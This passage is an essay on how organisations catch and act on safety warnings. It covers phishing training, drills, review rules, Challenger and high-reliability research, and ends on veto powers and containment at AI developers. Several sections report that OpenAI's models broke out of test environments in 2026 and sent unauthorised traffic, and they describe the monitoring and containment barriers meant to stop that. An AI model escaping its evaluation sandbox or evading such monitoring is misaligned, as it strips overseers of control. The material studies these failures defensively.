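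*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly divided them into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds during 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw training material, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

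The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

An improvement of 1.7 percentage points does little to stop an attacker who needs only one click. Suppose he sends 100 employees an email that fools one untrained person in ten, and each decides independently. The chance that somebody clicks is above 99.9 per cent, and it stays there if training lowers the individual rate to 8.3 per cent. Even with ten recipients, training lowers the chance only from 65 to 58 per cent.

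One reason for the small effect is that few people studied the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. Completing a static page brought no such benefit. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the exercise itself helped, since conscientious people would presumably finish both. But people who work through a set of questions may well be more careful than those who scroll to the end of a page.

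All the employees also had to take an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. This comparison wasn't an experiment, and it would miss a benefit that lasted for years without fading. Earlier studies found that what people learn in such courses fades within months, so such a benefit is unlikely. An organisation may still need the course to satisfy a regulator, but shouldn't rely on it for protection.

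Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit from either lectures or interactive exercises among 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. The title slightly overstates the finding, because the untrained group had only 462 people. That gives a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, too wide to detect an effect as small as San Diego's. A more useful result is that in 36 to 55 per cent of the cases they compared, somebody reported the fake email before anyone clicked on it. A security team that acts on the first report can protect colleagues who would have been fooled.

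More teaching may not help, because people mostly know what phishing is. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested 4,554 employees of a partner company and found that a warning about the consequences of failing again worked at least as well as training material. Even the employees who most often fell for the test emails said the material taught them nothing new. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, and that phishing exploits lapses of attention more than ignorance.

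A system that tolerates such lapses is a better defence. In early 2017 Google began requiring its staff to log in with physical security keys, which won't work on a fake website. The following year it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had since lost a work account to phishing. That is the company's own claim, but the keys illustrate what Yudkowsky means by deep security, because they work even when an employee doesn't spot a fake.

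### Practice with feedback

An engineer who checks networks for a living has a different problem from an employee reading email. She may inspect a hundred sealed environments before she meets an open one, and by then she may have stopped expecting it. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

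Wolfe's later experiments suggested that the volunteers' criterion had shifted, so they said "nothing there" more readily, though they could still see tools as well as before. Short bursts of practice with frequent tools and immediate feedback moved the criterion back. This is a good argument for drills, which let people encounter a rare danger often enough to keep looking for it.

Medicine has some of the best evidence that drills work. In about one birth in fifty at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, the baby's shoulder became stuck after the head was out, and staff had a few minutes to free it. The hospital began requiring its midwives and doctors to practise freeing the shoulder on a mannequin every year. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the share of these babies who were injured had fallen from 9.3 to 2.3 per cent. The study had no control group and other changes may have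 helped, but injuries fell by a large amount, and they matter more than test scores.

Simulator training also helped in a randomised trial. In 2002 Neal Seymour and colleagues trained half of 16 surgical residents on a virtual-reality simulator, then watched all of them operate on real patients' gallbladders. The untrained residents were five times as likely to injure the gallbladder or burn other tissue. The trial was small, and in both medical studies people learned to handle a problem their teachers already understood. The studies don't show that practice helps anyone discover a flaw nobody has thought of.

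Red-team exercises come closer to that. An organisation hires people to attack it, usually without telling most of the staff, and sees what they can get past. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried banned items through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Such a result shows how weak a defence is, but there is much less evidence on whether the defenders improve afterwards. They are more likely to improve if the testers explain what they did and come back to try again.

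An evaluation team could run its own drill. Someone outside the team would occasionally add a connection to an isolated dummy server and record whether the team found it before starting an evaluation. The team would learn within the hour whether its check worked. It should know that these drills happen, and that it must treat every connection it finds as real until someone confirms otherwise.

Real incidents offer practice too, if people discuss them honestly. In a blameless review, staff reconstruct what each person knew and why each decision seemed reasonable at the time, and managers don't punish honest mistakes. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples in a 2013 meta-analysis and found that debriefs, in which people discuss how a task went, improved performance by roughly 25 per cent on average. This supports holding reviews, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving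 out blame.

The case for leaving blame out of reviews is that people hide what might get them punished. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital wards in the 1990s, she was surprised to find that the better-led teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors. She concluded that nurses on those teams were more willing to admit their errors. A safety organisation that introduces blameless reviews should therefore expect the number of reported incidents to rise at first, and a manager whose bonus depends on that number will have a reason to end the reviews.

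### The personal cost

People who acquire the habit may be unable to leave it at work. The professionals interviewed by Schoenmakers and colleagues mostly spoke well of the security mindset, but they also described pressure on their mental health, tension with colleagues and damage to personal relationships. Earlier writing on the mindset hadn't mentioned these problems. Schneier had joked that security people can't enter a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. The Washington homework describes in cheerful terms how students may start thinking about security over breakfast or while walking the dog.

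Commenters on Schneier's essay described the social side of this. One complained that when he pointed out a weakness, people objected to him thinking like a criminal and not to the poor security. Another observed that people look for company in which they can let their guard down, and that considering every threat all the time would be crippling. An employer can't do much about an employee's personal relationships, but it can make sure that she isn't the only person on a team whose job is to object.

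Surveys suggest security staff are under strain. According to IT Brew's *Why cybersecurity professionals should practice mindfulness* (2025), 66 per cent of people the professional body ISACA surveyed in 2024 found their work more stressful than five years earlier. *Associations Between IT Job Stressors and Anxiety, Depression, and Stress* cites a British survey of 302 people in which 22 per cent worked more than 48 hours a week. In the same body's report, 32 per cent said worries about an attack on their organisation kept them awake, up from 22 per cent the year before.

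These figures don't show that security work is worse than other demanding jobs, because the surveys had no comparison group and exhausted people may be especially keen to answer. They also don't explain what causes the burnout. In 2015, Sathya Chandran Sundaramurthy and colleagues looked for the cause in a six-month study from inside a corporate security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks. They found a self-reinforcing cycle. Managers who doubted the analysts' skills gave them little freedom, so the analysts did repetitive work, learned little, and gave their managers no reason to trust them with more. A study of one centre can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that a mindfulness course wouldn't fix the main problem.

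### Why safety staff have left AI developers

Safety researchers who resigned from AI companies have written mostly about their influence there and seldom about their hours. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities. He joined Anthropic the same month, so he was tired of OpenAI rather than of the work itself.

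Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI that spring because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares back. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, left on friendlier terms in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely and to be independent of the industry he was writing about.

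Anthropic, like OpenAI, has faced this complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation.

These statements are a biased sample, since people who leave for a better salary rarely publish a letter explaining why. Each also gives only one side of a disagreement. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticising it, so we can infer little from the silence of others who left earlier. But Kokotajlo's choice is hard to explain by pay, and a developer that responds to such resignations by raising salaries will probably lose the same kind of people again.

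If the most worried people resign first, the remaining staff will be less worried on average. The company may then require more evidence of danger before it stops, even if nobody decided to raise the standard.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Staff can also stay in their jobs but stop being honest. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly written tests, which covered subjects such as launch procedures and the handling of codes. Investigators looking into drug use had found that one officer had texted test answers to others. By the end of January the Air Force had implicated 92 officers, about half of the base's launch crews. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and kept quiet.

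The pass mark was 90 per cent, and most of these officers could probably have reached it without cheating. When the Air Force quickly retested nearly all its launch officers, the average score was about 95 per cent. But commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers saw anything below 100 as a failure. After visiting the missile bases, Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, said the demand for perfection had created a climate of undue stress and fear.

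Hardly anyone could have met that standard honestly for long. Suppose an officer took three 30-question tests a month and had a 99 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. She would get full marks on a single test about three times in four, but her chance of getting full marks on all 36 tests in a year would be about 1 in 50,000. Commanders who saw a long run of perfect scores should have suspected the tests. They also couldn't use the scores to tell who needed more training, because everyone got full marks.

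The launch officers belonged to the personnel reliability programme, which requires members to report each other's difficulties. Yet the cheating came out through an unrelated drugs investigation. A duty to report does little when reporting would ruin a friend's career over something many colleagues are also doing.

Nine commanders lost their posts, and the head of the missile wing resigned. The Air Force kept the 90 per cent pass mark but stopped recording individual scores, so 91 and 100 counted the same. It also put more emphasis on simulator training, asked the crews what else should change, and introduced extra pay. Because it made these changes at about the same time, nobody can tell which helped most. An AI evaluator that ranked its staff by how few mistakes they admitted would risk the same trouble, and its managers might learn of it only after an accident.

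### What makes people stay

Pay has some effect on whether staff stay. In ISACA's 2024 survey, about half of the respondents attributed departures to poor pay or better offers elsewhere, and nearly as many blamed stress, though they were explaining why other people had left. In 2000, Rodger Griffeth, Peter Hom and Stefan Gaertner pooled research on employees in many occupations and found that pay only weakly predicted who left, and was a worse predictor than job satisfaction or commitment to the organisation. A small nonprofit that pays far less than its competitors will still lose people, but once salaries are reasonable, raising them probably does less to keep staff than managers hope.

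The evidence for rotation is strong only over short periods. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed many more after the first half hour, unless they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests. Anyone who reads logs for a whole shift should therefore get regular breaks or other work. Moving people between jobs every year or two may also prevent the boredom that Sundaramurthy and colleagues saw, but they would leave just as they have learned what normal traffic looks like.

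Authority matters in both the resignation letters and the security operations centre, but neither is an experiment. There is better evidence on being heard. In a 2013 study of a restaurant chain, Elizabeth McClean, Ethan Burris and James Detert found that staff speaking up more was associated with fewer departures where managers were willing and able to change things, and with more departures where they weren't. The reason probably carries over to AI laboratories, because an employee who raises a concern and sees nothing happen learns something discouraging about her employer. A company that asks its safety staff for warnings but gives nobody the power to act on them may lose those staff faster than if it had never asked.

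## Who can stop the work, and who is heard

An engineer's warning stops an evaluation only if someone with the power to stop it believes her. Several people usually have to approve a risky step, and the rule for combining their answers affects which errors the organisation makes, even if they are all equally careful.

### Three reviewers and three rules

Suppose n reviewers look at each proposed evaluation. Each reviewer blocks a safe evaluation with probability a and passes a dangerous one with probability b, and their errors are independent. The organisation could require all the reviewers to approve, or it could let the work start as soon as any one does.

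all must approve: false alarms = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, misses = bⁿ

any one may approve: false alarms = aⁿ, misses = 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If every reviewer must approve an evaluation, a dangerous one starts only when all of them miss the danger, but a single nervous reviewer can block a safe one. If one approval is enough, one careless reviewer can allow a dangerous evaluation to start. The table shows the results for three reviewers who are each wrong one time in ten. The last two columns assume 1,000 evaluations, 20 of them dangerous.

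| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Safe evaluations blocked | Dangerous evaluations started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% | 98 | 2 |
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 0.1% | 266 | 0.02 |
| Two of the three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% | 27 | 0.6 |
| Any one of the three may approve | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1 | 5.4 |

In signal detection theory, a single reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.6, and three reviewers together have a sensitivity of 3.7 or 3.8, whichever rule they follow. Adding reviewers therefore makes the organisation better at telling dangerous work from safe work, while the choice of rule mostly changes its criterion, which is how readily it stops work.

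With these figures, letting any one reviewer approve is best if a miss does less than about 5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Requiring all three to approve is best if a miss does more than 441 times as much harm, and a majority vote is best in between. If a false alarm loses a day of work, requiring all three is best only when a miss would do more harm than losing 441 days of work. That might well be true of a break-in at another company, but not of a spoiled set of test results.

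The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, analysed models of this kind. They call an organisation a hierarchy if every level must approve a project and a polyarchy if any one unit can. For two reviewers, they suggest imagining that both have reported and that they disagree. If the organisation would go ahead anyway, it gains nothing by requiring a second approval. If it would stop, it should require both. In symbols, it should require both when

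q × M × b(1 − b) > (1 − q) × D × a(1 − a)

where q is the share of projects that are dangerous, M is the harm from a miss and D is the harm from a false alarm.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that an organisation can reduce both errors by combining the two forms. For example, nine reviewers could sit in three panels of three, and a project could go ahead if any panel approved it unanimously. They would block only 2 per cent of safe projects and pass 0.3 per cent of dangerous ones. With enough layers, both errors shrink almost to nothing, and the only limit is the cost of the reviewers.

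The political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication can make a public agency more reliable, even though it looks wasteful. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended his work to cover two kinds of error, approving an unsafe launch and delaying a safe one, and used it to study NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Requiring a second approval prevents some errors of the first kind but causes some of the second, so adding duplication is not always an improvement.

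### When anyone may go ahead

Many organisations unknowingly let any one person approve dangerous work, though few would choose such a rule. For example, a team that one reviewer has turned down may be free to ask another. The same is normally true across separate organisations, since each decides for itself what to build or publish.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when several well-meaning agents can each act alone, a harmful initiative is more likely to go ahead the more agents there are. Each agent estimates how much good the initiative would do, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Their errors are random and unbiased, but the agent who acts is the one with the highest estimate, which is usually too high. If the true value is −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of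 1, a single agent will go ahead by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. With 20, it is 97 per cent. In one hypothetical case, 20 countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphates into the air, and one does so although the other 19 have decided against it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. An agent can do this without talking to the others. She supposes that her decision matters, which would mean everyone else had decided not to act, and asks what she should believe in that case. In one version of their model, she should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. Sharing data and reasoning first is simpler, but it isn't always possible, and the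 agents may still disagree afterwards.

A critic's reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. That is a fair objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it has less force when one mistake would be very hard to reverse. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm, and nobody has been able to undo it.

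The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If any one member of a group can permanently block a project, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will give up too many good projects. A lone objector therefore has some reason to doubt herself too. But the model assumes that everyone's information is equally good. An engineer who has loaded a public web page from inside a supposedly sealed network knows something her colleagues don't, and she should show them the page before the group considers whether she should defer to the majority.

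### Reviewers who share a mistake

If all three reviewers must approve, the model predicts a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, assuming their mistakes are independent. In the unchecked evaluation, all three would probably have read the same note from the contractor. Suppose each reviewer still misses one danger in ten, but half of those misses come from a false document that all three trust. Together they would then miss about 5 per cent of dangers, which is half the rate for one reviewer but 50 times what the model predicts.

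Reviewers also share a deadline and a boss, and they may work less hard because they know others are checking. Scott Sagan, who studied insider threats with Matthew Bunn, has called this social shirking. If each of the three became careless enough to let through 46 per cent of dangerous evaluations, together they would catch no more than one careful reviewer.

Sah and Stiglitz acknowledge that they leave incentives out. They also assume that reviewers tell each other only whether they approve, not why. Real reviewers can explain their reasons, which helps if one has found a flaw but can spread a mistake if the most senior person speaks first.

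An organisation can make its reviewers more independent by giving them different evidence. One reviewer might test the network from the inside while another reads its configuration without having seen the contractor's note. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls AI developers, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe how NASA uses a separate team, with its own managers and budget, for software that could endanger astronauts. They think such a team needs independent methods, managers and funding, since a team with its own methods can still lose its funding if it annoys the manager who controls its budget.

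### The launch of Challenger

On paper, NASA needed near-unanimous approval to fly a shuttle. Managers at its contractors, centres and headquarters all had to certify that their part was ready. Challenger had passed every level of this review when it took off on 28 January 1986. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

The fault was in a joint of one of the two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, to keep hot gas from escaping. Both rings were in the same joint, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, so cold weather that stiffened one also stiffened the other. Launch morning was unusually cold for Florida, at 36 degrees Fahrenheit (2 degrees Celsius), according to Astronomy.

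The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had told NASA on a conference call that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. They advised against launching below 53 degrees, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's booster managers attacked the reasoning, although one of them said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch, without giving the engineers a vote.

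The people at Thiokol who understood the joint had no control over the company's veto. The NASA officials with the final say never heard about the argument, and nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call. The upper levels of review relayed the lower levels' judgement, so several signatures gave little more protection than one.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that contractors usually had to show that a flight was safe, but that this time he and his colleagues had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't do so with the charts they had, partly because those covered only the flights on which rings had been damaged. The full record was much clearer, with ring damage on all four of the coolest launches and on three of about 20 warmer ones. NASA and Thiokol already had those figures, but nobody put them together that evening.

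The rings had been showing damage since 1981. Each time, engineers studied the damage and judged it acceptable, which made the next case look normal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, objected that NASA had treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety when the damage was a warning. On one flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way through a ring, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers didn't intend the beam to crack at all. He also found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers' estimate implied an average of one loss in more than 270 years of daily launches.

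Diane Vaughan's original example of normalisation of deviance was NASA's acceptance of the damaged rings. In a summary of her research for wildland firefighters, Vaughan (1997) focused on the conditions that already existed at NASA and the signs that people there had ignored or misread, rather than on the final decision. Her study concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. This finding is uncomfortable for a safety organisation because an inspector who checked only whether people had followed procedure would have found little wrong.

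Allinson complains in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that Vaughan's account makes the disaster look inevitable and the people involved look like parts of a machine. Slater and Pomeroy's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (2024) criticises earlier studies for relying on a single cause such as normalisation, and instead maps how decisions passed between NASA and its contractors. Vaughan explains well how a damaged seal became acceptable over five years, but she explains less well the night before the launch, when the engineers no longer found it acceptable and four managers overruled them in a vote that excluded them.

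*Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) recounts that NASA adopted numerical risk assessment for the shuttle after the Challenger accident. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank struck the wing. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about one in ten of the flights for which pictures existed, and NASA had come to regard this as a maintenance problem.

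### Giving juniors the right to halt the work

In the 1980s Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer accidents than expected. They looked at air traffic control, nuclear power and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where crews of mostly very young sailors land jets on a short, moving runway.

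"The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization" reported in 1987 that even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck could stop flight operations at once without asking a superior, and had a duty to do so if he saw danger. Officers might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they wouldn't punish him for being wrong. Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm later described a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony. He had lost the tool himself, so the whole crew could see that people who admitted mistakes would be commended.

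Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew this research together in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They describe people in such organisations as preoccupied with small failures, reluctant to accept simple explanations, attentive to what happens on the front line and practised at recovering from surprises. They also describe deference to expertise, meaning that in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank. At Thiokol, by contrast, the experts lost control of the decision as it became urgent.

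A right to halt the work does much less harm if the halt is temporary. Without a time limit, it could lead to the same errors as the all-must-approve rule, in which the most nervous person decides. Suppose that any one of the three reviewers can halt an evaluation for an hour while someone tests the network, and that the test result decides whether it resumes. The 266 false alarms in the table would then cause 266 hours of delay instead of the loss of 266 evaluations. The objector also gets time, which Boisjoly did not have, to find evidence that might persuade the others. If people still disagree after the hour, a different rule can decide whether to resume.

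Frequent stops don't prove that such an organisation is working well. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that they may come from vigilant supervision or from poor work earlier on. They would rather know how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. An organisation can let people object often without ever changing a decision in response.

For its research on high reliability, the Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had failed, so some of the habits it found may also be common where accidents happen. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched the archives of US nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental detonation and seemed highly reliable. He found a series of dangerous near-accidents, and people in the chain of command who had an interest in playing them down. The Berkeley findings may also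 transfer poorly to AI evaluation teams, which often face a model nobody has tested before, whereas a carrier crew repeats the same operation thousands of times a year.

Another criticism is that managers can't install a culture as they would a component. On Toyota's production lines, a worker who sees a fault can pull an overhead "andon cord", which calls for help and can stop the line. General Motors saw the system first-hand at a California factory it ran jointly with Toyota from 1984. Jeffrey Liker, who studies Toyota, told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 about a General Motors manager whose boss ordered him to photograph every inch of that factory and make his own look the same. The manager knew it wouldn't work, because he couldn't photograph the workers' motivation or their relations with management. In 2009 the sociologist Susan Silbey made the related criticism that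 talk of "safety culture" often treats safety as a matter of employees' attitudes and leaves out who holds power over whom.

The research is still useful to an AI developer. Kroll and colleagues warn against cultures of "no bad news" and constant rush, and recommend senior posts for safety staff and rewards for curmudgeons, people who criticise everything. A company could introduce the posts next month, but convincing junior staff that stopping a run is safe for them would take longer. They will judge that mainly by what happened to the last person who did it. A manager who publicly thanks someone for a false alarm that lost a day's work gives staff better evidence than a policy document does.

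### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), who saw the messages, reported this in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

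OpenAI employees told the Times that President Greg Brockman and Chief Information Security Officer Dane Stuckey made many daily security decisions, and that Chief Executive Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. Outside researchers had trouble being heard. In July, the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI that it could break into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a nonprofit called the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. The report made no progress through the official channel until one of the foundation's analysts directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. Their response is encouraging, but most people who find a flaw don't have friends at OpenAI and would have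 to rely on the official channel.

A November Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), examined how the company protected its own secrets, not how it tested its models. Five people said that employees had been raising concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their main complaint was that the company kept most of its code in one shared store, so anyone with access could read details of many projects unrelated to their work. The store's size and disorder may once have discouraged intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

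After a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal systems in 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a programme manager, sent the board a memo saying the company wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him the following spring and said the memo wasn't the reason, as Fortune (2024) reported.

OpenAI disputes much of this. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes every concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them and acted immediately on the flaws that outside researchers reported. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster". Another spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. The company added that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain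 its models' weights. By then it had also slowed some development and moved engineers to security work.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and journalists tend to look for warnings that came true. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, most of them probably about dangers that never materialise. Outsiders don't know how many warnings OpenAI's leaders received or how many they acted on, so they can't estimate how well the leaders told good warnings from bad ones. Hearing the warnings might not have been enough either. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers noticed some of the models' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand how much it mattered until an audit in July.

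The executives' reported answer is more damaging than their decision to go ahead. They could have explained why the monitoring was adequate, or asked how long better monitoring would take. A release date has no bearing on whether a danger is real, so managers who answer every warning by citing the schedule are not distinguishing real dangers from false alarms, however many warnings they read.

### Who has a veto

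Employees who fail to persuade their managers can try to reach someone with the power to overrule those managers. AI developers have created several bodies that look as if they might have this power.

| Body | What it can do | Can it stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards | No |
| Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board | Oversee safety decisions and halt a release | Yes, on paper |
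| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose a majority of the directors | Only indirectly, through the board |
| Outside evaluators working inside a developer | See what employees see and raise concerns | No |
| Outside auditors | Check a company's claims | No |
| European Commission | Restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Yes, within the EU |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules, under which an advisory group of company leaders from different departments recommends safeguards, senior management can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured the committee's power to halt one when they agreed to the company's restructuring. That November the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, declined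 to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release. After the models' escape in 2026, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. But the power to halt releases offers little protection against a model that escapes while the company is still testing it.

Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can change who sits on the board, but that is too slow to stop an evaluation due to start within hours. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy had the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether safeguards were sufficient, after consulting the board and the trust. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils approve the company's response to a dangerous ability.

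A board may fail even when it uses its clearest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The dispute showed that a board can overrule a chief executive only if staff and investors accept the decision, though it wasn't about whether to stop a particular model.

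Outsiders have even less power over work inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but point out that no developer has named anyone outside the company who can stop anything. Anthropic compared its plan to bank supervision, but a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for its pay, follows a known series of steps from a question to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. Even these powers only help if the supervisor uses them. Switzerland's regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but never used its strongest powers.

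Audits can at least show a board or a government what managers have left out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to read governance records, interview staff and examine how a company makes safety decisions, as well as test its models. An auditor with that access could have asked to see OpenAI's warning emails and the replies. At present, developers usually grant private access through individual contracts, and they have considerable influence over when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and they say the top two aren't yet feasible. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest.

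Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and let an outside supervisor halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents work outside a sandbox. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, and a contract would give it the power to halt these actions until a law did. For now, they ask developers only to publish who can stop what, with a name, a date, some figures, and evidence that someone has used or tested that power. They admit that no theory shows their measures will work.

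In the three-reviewer model, three insiders who shared a false document let through 5 per cent of dangerous evaluations between them. If an outsider who is no more skilful, but who doesn't rely on that document, must also approve, the figure falls to 0.5 per cent, while false alarms rise from 27 to 34 per cent. The extra false alarms are worth accepting for a few actions that could do irreversible harm, but not for routine tests, so the list of actions that need the outsider's approval should be short. They aren't worth accepting for any action if the outsider has to rely on the company for all her evidence, because she will then read the same false document as everyone else.

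## How containment is designed, and where it failed in 2026

An outside supervisor can refuse to let an evaluation begin, but once it is running, only barriers built beforehand confine the model. These barriers, which can be walls, software or procedures, are its containment. Microbiologists have worked on containment since the 1940s. AI developers started much later, and some of their barriers failed in 2026.

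### Designing the barriers

A designer first has to identify what must not get out and who or what might move it. A virus can leave a laboratory by accident in a worker's lungs or in waste water. Someone who steals a model's weights has to copy a huge file. But a model under evaluation can do harm without its weights being copied, because a few short commands to another company's computers may be enough.

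The right barrier depends on these answers. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights of the most capable models take up terabytes, and its stricter security levels include hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take about 116 days to get out, whether the thief was a foreign hacker or a bribed engineer. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits were ineffective or too disruptive to ordinary work. The limit also would not stop the short commands. Research findings are even harder to contain because a brief conversation can give some of them away, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out.

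In the unchecked evaluation, the team would probably want several barriers. It would isolate the test machine from every network the test doesn't need. It would give each person and program only the access the task requires, to limit what someone could reach with a stolen password. A two-person rule would prevent anyone from changing the network settings alone. Logs would record what the model and the staff did, but they help only if somebody reads them in time to act. The team also needs a way to stop the run, which it should test before an emergency to confirm that every copy of the model stops.

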